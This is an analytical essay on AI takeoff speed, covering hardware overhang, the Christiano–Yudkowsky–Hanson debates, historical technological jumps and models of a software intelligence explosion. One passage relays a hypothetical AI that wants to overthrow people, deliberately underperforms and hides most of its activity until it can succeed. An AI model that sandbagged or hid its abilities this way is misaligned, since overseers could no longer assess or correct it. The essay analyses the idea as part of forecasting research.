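Chips that aren't needed for training can run finished systems, so with a hardware overhang, many copies could start work at once. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which someone writes the software before the hardware to run it is cheap.

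Shulman and Sandberg argued that an overhang would make takeoff sudden, assuming that an AI gets more done with more hardware because it can run faster, be larger or be copied many times. Suppose that in 2040 running one copy of a human-level AI would take all of the largest computer a project could afford, and computers double in power every two years. If the software is ready in 2040, the project starts with one copy and can't run a thousand until 2060, unless it finds more efficient software. If the software is ready only in 2060, the project can run a thousand copies on the first day.

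So the important question is whether hardware or software will be the last thing missing. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg gave reasons to think it would be software. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and computer science had twenty times as many people, but AI hadn't improved nearly as much. He suspected that researchers had to make certain discoveries one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. He also acknowledged that better hardware had clearly helped in some fields, including chess and computer vision.

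Shulman and Sandberg's argument and Davidson's both imply a fast takeoff when chips are plentiful compared with what human-level AI needs. They seem to conflict because Shulman and Sandberg expected a gradual takeoff if human-level AI came early, while Davidson expects a fast one if it is easy to build, which would also make it come early. But Shulman and Sandberg's early AI arrives as soon as computers are barely powerful enough, leaving no hardware to spare, while Davidson's easy AI needs little computation compared with what the world already has. The arrival date matters only as a clue to how much spare hardware there is.

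If AI takes far more computing power to train than to run, there will be an overhang even if hardware was the last requirement to be met. In most of Davidson's simulations, the world can run 10 billion human-level AIs within two years of training the first. He also thinks that if nobody can train human-level AI by about 2035, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best systems available by then.

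Developers may use up part of this surplus before human-level AI arrives. They can give a weaker system more computing power for each task, for instance by letting it reason at length or generating many answers and choosing the best. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that this alone could bring human-level AI forward by about five years. The first human-level systems would then need a lot of computing power to run, leaving fewer chips for extra copies.

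### How many researchers today's chips could run

Chan and colleagues get their figure of millions of AI researchers from a short calculation. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, typically a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced on average about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues take as one working day for a human researcher. Dividing gives

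10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

or 20 million. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way in the tokens needed for a day's research, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research skills would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also assigns all of OpenAI's capacity for running models to research. If the company kept 90 percent for customers, the central estimate would fall to 2 million. The figure of 5 × 10⁵ tokens is how many models used in the tests, and doing a day's work as well as an expert may take more. Finally, 20 million researchers might not make progress thousands of times as fast as a few thousand do, since they might duplicate each other's work or have to wait for experimental results.

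The assumption about running costs is the easiest to doubt. *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the first AI to do a task well may be very expensive to run. Demand for AI could also push up the price of chips, though this would affect who ran the copies more than how many the world could run. Davidson still expected AI to be cheaper than people by the time it could do their work. When he wrote, a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost $1 an hour to rent. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so matching it would have cost about $10 an hour. But the first human-level AI may use its computing power much less efficiently than a brain does.

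A stronger reply is that running costs fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task and performance level. The table shows how long a tenfold annual fall would take to offset a high initial cost.

| Running cost compared with today's systems | Researchers OpenAI's chips could run at first | Time until they could run 20 million |
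|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 million | none |
| 100 times as much | 200,000 | 2 years |
| 10,000 times as much | 2,000 | 4 years |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 20 | 6 years |

OpenAI could still run 200,000 AI researchers at once if they cost 100 times as much to run as today's systems. At about 10,000 times the cost, it could run only as many as a large AI company now employs. Even then, falling prices would still produce the overhang in about four years, or somewhat later without newer chips, since better hardware accounts for part of the fall.

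The wait depends on which estimate of the price decline is right. A system that started out 10,000 times as expensive to run as today's would take 5.7 years to become as cheap if prices fell 5-fold a year, but only two years if they fell 100-fold a year.

All these figures are for abilities that AI already has, mostly on tests with short questions. A skill such as running a month-long research project might get cheaper more slowly. Still, the general pattern extends to several kinds of test. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced AI.

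Falling costs would also keep enlarging the automated workforce after it appeared. Chan and colleagues note that, at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of AI researchers by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the hundredfold increase would take two years, even if the AI researchers did nothing to speed up the gains.

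### Whether building AI early avoids an overhang

If the danger is a large stock of idle chips, one response is to build AI before the stock gets large. Sandberg made an early version of this argument in *Why early singularities are softer*. He wrote that people who expected a late and sudden takeoff should try to remove the software obstacles now, though he thought this was probably very hard. He also suggested working on detailed simulations of human brains, which he thought depended more on hardware. But this could also lead to a sudden takeoff if the neuroscience turned out to be the last thing missing. He mentioned slowing down Moore's law too, but doubted that anyone would want to. The same reasoning suggests that a pause in AI development would make takeoff more sudden if companies kept making better chips during the pause.

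The argument takes the growth of hardware as given. That was reasonable when AI chips were a small part of the semiconductor industry. In the early 2020s they brought in about $20 billion of its $550 billion in revenue, according to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. But AI that works attracts investment in hardware, as in the "wake up" in Davidson's model. Companies are buying AI chips because AI already works well enough to sell, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

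A rush to build AI early could therefore leave more spare hardware than a slower approach. The world's AI computing power has lately grown 2.6-fold a year. If spending had stayed flat, the amount of computing power bought would have grown only about 1.5-fold a year, through cheaper chips. Five years at the faster rate multiply the total by about 120, which takes twelve years at the slower rate. So a rush that reached human-level AI in five years would leave more spare hardware than a slower approach that took less than twelve, assuming the AI needed the same hardware to run in both cases.

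The comparison depends on how much people would have spent on chips without the rush. If demand from games, phones and scientific computing, or from investors waiting for a breakthrough, had kept the slower growth at 1.8-fold a year, it would catch up in about eight years instead of twelve, which would strengthen the case for building AI early. A pause that investors expected to end soon might not slow their purchases much, and chips would pile up while it lasted.

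## Whether capability would rise gradually or jump

Dividing a gap in effective compute by a growth rate gives the length of takeoff only if AI's abilities rise fairly steadily as effective compute grows. AI might instead stay of limited use until it crossed a threshold and then become enormously powerful. In that case, most of the change would come at the very end, even if computing power had grown smoothly.

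### Christiano's argument

The best-known argument against such a jump comes from Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed passage by passage. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version. So before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
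2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
3. So radical change will arrive before the most powerful AI does.

Yudkowsky grants that a worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, but that leaves open how much earlier it comes. Physicists in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. An earlier version of the pile couldn't quite sustain a chain reaction, and by his account it existed about an hour before the one that could.

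For AI trained as it is now, the lead is probably longer. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's central estimates, a developer can train a system with a tenth of the effective compute about seven months earlier. That gives people enough time to notice the weaker system, but hardly enough to reorganise an economy around it. The figure also assumes that the crucial improvement comes from scale, and if it comes from a new idea instead, there may be no weaker version to notice.

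Most of the dispute is about whether a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect.

### Inventions that need a last piece

Yudkowsky argues that many inventions do almost nothing until the last piece is in place. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew just 80 percent slower. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little new technology by his account, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a clear forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

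Yudkowsky tells the story of the Chicago reactor at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies away, and if it causes more than one, the reaction grows. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, calculated that the pile would pass this threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. The finished pile averaged 1.0006 further splits per split. At 0.9994, its neutron intensity would have levelled off, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

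So a technology can start working very suddenly, but Christiano's argument is about effects on the world, and these examples help Yudkowsky less there. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the Wright Flyer's top speed as about 30 miles an hour. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the first nonstop Atlantic crossing came sixteen years later. The reactor led to a bomb in under three years, but this took a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The bomb is Yudkowsky's strongest example, since no earlier bomb had destroyed even a tenth of a city.

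*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the debate, summarises Christiano's separate answer about AlphaGo. He thinks Go programs improved suddenly because too few people had cared about them to make the smaller improvements in between. When a small improvement is worth a lot of money, somebody usually makes it, so he expects fewer surprises like AlphaGo in a field with trillions of dollars of investment.

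Yudkowsky also argues that AI's effects could jump even if its abilities didn't. Regulators might keep weaker AI out of most of the economy, or AI might hold itself back. In the 2022 essay's example, an AI wants to overthrow people and has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months. If it would need an IQ of 800 to succeed, its best plan is to act less capable than it is for a year. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would also do nothing suspicious, while one certain of hiding everything might act at once.

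The possibility that an AI could hide its abilities is a real gap in Christiano's argument, because it requires no jump in ability. But the AI would already need aims that gave it a reason to hide them, and it would have to underperform consistently without its developers noticing. It could also still do a great deal of profitable work while hiding its most dangerous abilities.

### Hanson and many small improvements

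Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this argument in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson asked whether a small team with self-improving tools could outpace everyone else. He imagined a company called UberTool that would secretly use its tools to improve those tools until it was productive enough to take over most industries.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from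 a large community" of builders and users.

Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds would double every week to every month, far faster than anything Christiano calls slow, but he doubted that one project would get far ahead of the rest. He thought the first farmers and industrialists had gained smaller leads over their rivals than earlier winners in the history of life had, mainly because by then information leaked and people could copy one another.

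Yudkowsky answered that some insights are much larger than others. Calculus, for example, made many kinds of problems easier to solve. Hanson agreed that a few insights are very broad, but thought most are narrow. They still disagreed about how much of intelligence depends on the broad ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compares intelligence to living organisms and industry, which progress through lots of little things, and contrasts it with academic subjects, which people often reduce to a simple essence.

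By 2023 Hanson put the chance of a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI at well under one percent. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, he reasons that very large single advances are rare, that technologies that improve abilities across the board are rare, and that one project can seldom keep a powerful technology secret for long, so all three together should be much rarer. This argument would be more convincing if the three were unrelated, but a discovery that made AI far better at research would be both large and broad for the same reason, and its owners would have an unusually strong motive to keep it secret.

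The recent history of language models has evidence for both sides. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. But the transformer was one fairly simple idea, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that its advantage over the older design keeps growing with scale. It was a large insight of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, but it spread as Hanson expected. Its inventors published it and everyone used it, so it didn't let one company dominate the field. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson says he would reconsider if a few papers received an unusually large share of the citations in recent AI research.

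### Apes and humans

Both of Yudkowsky's debates returned to a comparison between human and chimpanzee brains. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, roughly a threefold difference (Yudkowsky usually says fourfold, going by volume). Yet people have built nuclear power stations and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Chimpanzees have more neurons than rhesus monkeys by a similar factor, but the gap in ability is far smaller. So perhaps most increases in the size of AI systems will bring modest improvements, until one brings something like the human advantage over chimpanzees.

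Humans and chimpanzees split about seven million years ago, which is 1.4 percent of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, the economy would not have time to double over four years first, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. But nobody in the debate thinks AI must follow the same timetable as evolution.

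Christiano replies that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and had offspring, and being slightly better at science or at passing on knowledge barely helped with that. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both may have gone unused for millions of years. Once selection started to favour these abilities, they improved quickly. The 2022 essay compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump immediately, but only because it had ignored an obvious improvement. AI developers are trying to make useful systems all along, so they are unlikely to leave such easy gains unused.

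Yudkowsky accepts that this makes a difference but thinks the main lesson still holds. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If a modest number of genetic changes turned an ape brain into one that could master physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which its ancestors had needed, then small changes to a design can sometimes add many abilities at once. AI developers might find such a change too.

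In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply and asked why other animals have so little culture, meaning skills they learn from each other and build on. He gave 40 percent to the explanation that culture isn't much use until a species has other abilities, 45 percent to selection having neglected it, and 15 percent to cultural skills being too complicated to evolve quickly.

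Only the 45 percent explanation fits Christiano's reply well. It is plausible because language is useless without a listener, while selection acts mainly on individuals. The case for a real threshold rests on copying errors. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through an average of 10 learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent the average is 20, and at 99 percent it is 100. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture accumulate much faster. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might still grow gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point.

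He also gave only a 30 percent chance that AI developers would always pursue every simple, powerful improvement, since a whole field can work on the wrong ideas for years. Another commenter replied that developers don't need to be especially clever for Christiano's point to hold. They only need to choose more useful systems over less useful ones, whereas natural selection never selected for usefulness.

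Culture weakens the analogy in another way. People 10,000 years ago had about the same brains as people today but very little of their power. Yudkowsky himself says that building a nuclear plant took mental techniques that needed no new brain hardware. So much of the human advantage came from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. Language models start with a large part of that knowledge because they learn from human text. An AI that kept learning from its work and passed every lesson on to all its copies might still gain something comparable to culture.

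The analogy with human evolution shows that a modest change in brains can produce very broad new abilities, so a jump is possible, but it gives little idea of how likely one is. It is also a single case, and the change had intermediate stages. *Homo erectus* probably had language and spread across much of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do.

### Jumps in past technologies

Another way to judge the odds of a jump is to count how often technologies have jumped in the past. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last revised substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of progress at the old rate, and robust if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with the past trend.

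Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and twelve had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
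| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
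| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The rate of 12 in 38, or 32 percent, is more like an upper bound than an estimate, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of those jumps would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8 percent of the 50 technologies.

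These percentages cover long stretches of history. In any one year, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump, or 1 percent per decade. But such jumps accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's progress. If AI makes as much progress in the next decade as an ordinary technology does in a century, the 14 percent figure is probably a better guide than the 1 percent figure, though it also comes from trends that people chose for their jumps.

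Many of the jumps mattered less than their size suggests. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within about a month. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds. The Paris Gun set its altitude record while shelling Paris, mostly to frighten people. Measures of one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying to improve, though Grace lists that as a question still to check.

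Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception to gradual progress. Some people fit them into a gradual history by pointing out that they weren't clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* calls this choosing the measure to suit the story, since what mattered was that such a weapon was possible at all. That seems right, because the cost of the explosion wouldn't affect a general's decision to surrender.

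The Atlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were roughly four times as fast as ships. AI might similarly get cheaper and faster for years while people still have to check all its work, and then become reliable enough to work unchecked. Grace notes that someone watching both missile speed and missile range could have seen the 1957 jump coming.

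Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

Only two of the trends involved AI, and neither jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress at its earlier rate. Chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend was only two years old.

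### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Language models have improved smoothly in perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. In a comment on the 2021 debate, which the 2022 essay reports, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on a standard collection of text.

The writer Gwern replied that perplexity doesn't show what a model can do. GPT-3 had many abilities that nobody had predicted from its perplexity. OpenAI's researchers may have believed in 2015 that larger models would be better, but they couldn't have predicted that interesting behaviour would start at around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and become impressive at around a hundred billion.

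For example, suppose a job has many steps that must all go right, and each new model makes a tenth as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Steps in the job | Model A: 90% right per step | Model B: 99% right | Model C: 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |
| Average of the three jobs | 12% | 42% | 75% |

The 100-step job goes from hopeless to feasible in one generation, although accuracy per step improves steadily. The average over all three jobs rises much more evenly. An economy contains jobs of every length, which supports Christiano's view on total output. Yudkowsky cares more about whether AI can do a few particular things, such as designing a superweapon, and those could become possible as abruptly as any job in the table.

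Yudkowsky calls it a shell game to point to smooth trends and then expect the important abilities to arrive smoothly too, since nobody knows where on the curve those abilities lie. Christiano answers that he is happy to predict gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark in current use, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thinks these are the wrong ones. This is a fair way to settle bets, but the most dangerous abilities are the hardest to measure safely in advance.

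### What 2020 to 2026 can settle

Christiano would have predicted steady improvement and growing commercial use. Yudkowsky would have predicted much the same until a sudden end, so ordinary progress gives little evidence about which of them is right. They did find one disagreement to bet on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent.

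In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Commenters counted this as a win for Yudkowsky or close to one, though one doubted it met the exact terms. A win would lead someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally to trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano later said neither of them had thought about the question carefully enough to justify such a large change.

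The bet also tested when AI would become good at mathematics, not whether it would do so in a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, describes a series of tests whose problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and then 100 minutes. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but it was gradual.

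Investment has been closer to what Christiano expected. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky discussed whether the world would put hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars into AI. Christiano expected it would, while Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical because he thought regulation would keep the most profitable uses off the market. American spending on data centres has since reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky also expected the first transformative AI to need a new discovery rather than a larger GPT-3. Scale and steady gains in efficiency have taken language models much further than that view suggests, but transformative AI could still depend on a new discovery.

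Hanson's record is mixed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* readily faults him for seeing promise in Cyc, a project to build AI from a huge database of hand-written facts. He also expected machine minds to start as copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. He did better in doubting that one project would leave the others behind. Google and OpenAI solved the same five Olympiad problems in the same year, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart with similar abilities.

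World output would be a better test, but it has grown at about its usual pace, as both Christiano and Yudkowsky would expect at this stage. Christiano gives more than a 25 percent chance that, before 2045, automation will make the economy grow by over 10 percent a year for four years in a row. Yudkowsky's view makes that very unlikely. But Christiano admits that Yudkowsky would find it hard to win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world ended first.

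## When AI that improves AI would speed up

AI progress could speed up enormously without any sudden jump if AI systems did the research that improves AI and each improvement brought the next one sooner. Solomonoff (1985) expressed this idea in equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Ord retells Solomonoff's model in its simplest form. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, until AI systems that run on those computers take over their work. The AI engineers need two years for their first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

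2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never passes four years, however many doublings it includes. On paper, computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

Nobody expects that to happen, but it would follow from four assumptions. Every doubling must take the same amount of research, and faster computers must speed up all of that research, including every experiment. The engineers must move to each new chip as soon as they invent it, without paying for it or waiting for a factory to make it, and physics must allow endless improvement.

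Solomonoff's model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. This is false, but correcting it adds only modestly to the total time. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the research effort behind chips had to double about once for every five doublings of density, so each doubling takes about 15 percent more work than the last. With that correction, the doublings in the model would take 24 months, 14 months, 8 months and so on, for a total of 4.7 years instead of 4.

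The need to pay for the machines makes a bigger difference, and Solomonoff's own equations include it. In them, human researchers alone halve the price of computing every four years, and the pace rises in proportion to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial. The artificial part grows only as fast as money buys machines for it. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have, the price of computing in the equations reaches zero after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

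Solomonoff used the 11-year case for his own forecast. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a research community at least 100 times as large as the human one. He compared the effect to receiving everything from relativity to the laser in a single year. But he noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, such as the transistor, and he admitted that expecting this to continue indefinitely was a matter of faith.

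*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) repeats the argument with doublings that take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on, for a total of 36 months. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* sets out the assumptions and contrasts engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time from 18 months to perhaps 17, because their computers aren't what holds them back. If the engineers ran on chips and moved to ones six doublings better, they would work 64 times as fast. A problem that takes human engineers ten years would then take them less than two months.

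Engineers also need factories, instruments and customers, so to make this work Yudkowsky had to imagine the whole economy running on the same chips, with robots that sped up at the same rate. He called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". But he still thought that if chips became harder to improve so quickly that even ever-faster engineers made no progress, human engineers could never have kept Moore's law going for so long. This seems right for chips, because their density has risen far faster than the number of researchers, but the record for AI software is much less clear.

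### Returns on thinking

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks a more general question about what he calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI spends some effort improving itself, how much more thinking can it do afterwards, and how much further improvement does that thinking produce? Chalmers had asked nearly the same thing: whether a slightly more intelligent designer can design systems that are more intelligent by the same amount.

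One improvement isn't enough for compound growth, which requires using the gains from each improvement to make the next. A compiler, a program that turns code into efficient instructions for a machine, can compile its own code and run faster as a result. But its output stays the same, so compiling itself again gains nothing. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond and spending the interest.

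Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In what he calls a fizzle, the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one such AI would. In the middle case, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. In the explosive case, an AI improves its own software, or buys or steals access to more computers, fast enough that it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

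The historical evidence doesn't clearly favour any of the three. In chess, each tenfold increase in computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, which looks like a fizzle. But evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had for the step before. Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to apply any one of these curves to AI, because each describes a different process.

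He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at its usual pace past the point where computers would have a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as machines got better at improving them, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

Bostrom reduced the question to a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* quotes:

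rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work on itself, optimisation power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls or optimisation power grows faster than intelligence.

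Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because an AI that could read very fast would learn a lot from the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why the AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was less capable. The development of language models supports this objection, since developers trained them on much of the internet long before they came near human level. Bostrom gave no way to measure any of the three terms in his ratio, so the ratio alone can't show whether progress would speed up.

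### The standard model

Economists who study innovation have a formula that makes Bostrom's ratio more precise. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5, because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. At β = 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage gain, and when β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as the software improves. In Bostrom's terms, E^λ is optimisation power and A^(β−1) is recalcitrance.

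While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose AI takes over all of it, on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the formula gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

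The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*. As software improves, each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, as Kurzweil suggested. A software intelligence explosion occurs when an *r* above 1 makes progress accelerate dramatically without any new hardware.

Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and later doublings take more. The table compares three rates at which research could get harder.

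| AI researchers at work | Papers triple each time (r = 0.63) | Papers double each time (r = 1) | Papers rise by half each time (r = 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
| 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

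Research gets harder in all three cases. When the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and all the doublings together take eight months. When the number triples each time, progress keeps slowing but never stops, because the formula has no upper limit.

Progress with *r* below 1 can still be very fast for a while. In Forethought's example, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Over those ten months, software improves about thirtyfold. Forethought thinks this may be similar to a year's progress in today's best AI systems, including gains from better hardware and higher spending, but it would happen when AI could already do all of AI research.

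One objection to the model is that its AI researchers become more numerous rather than smarter. Ord says it describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. Even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, might achieve very little. Chan and colleagues extend the model to smarter AI by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable. The assumption could easily be too cautious, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

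### Estimating the returns from past research

Because *r* also describes human research, people can estimate it before AI takes over the research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields,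 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it, where progress would fade.

A count of papers is a poor measure of research effort because it leaves out people who train models at companies and publish nothing, as well as contributions from other fields. For example, language models commonly use "residual connections", a design that owes much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

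They therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget. On those figures, OpenAI's research input grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about 3-fold, which gives an *r* of 0.96. This measure leaves out the university research that OpenAI built on, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

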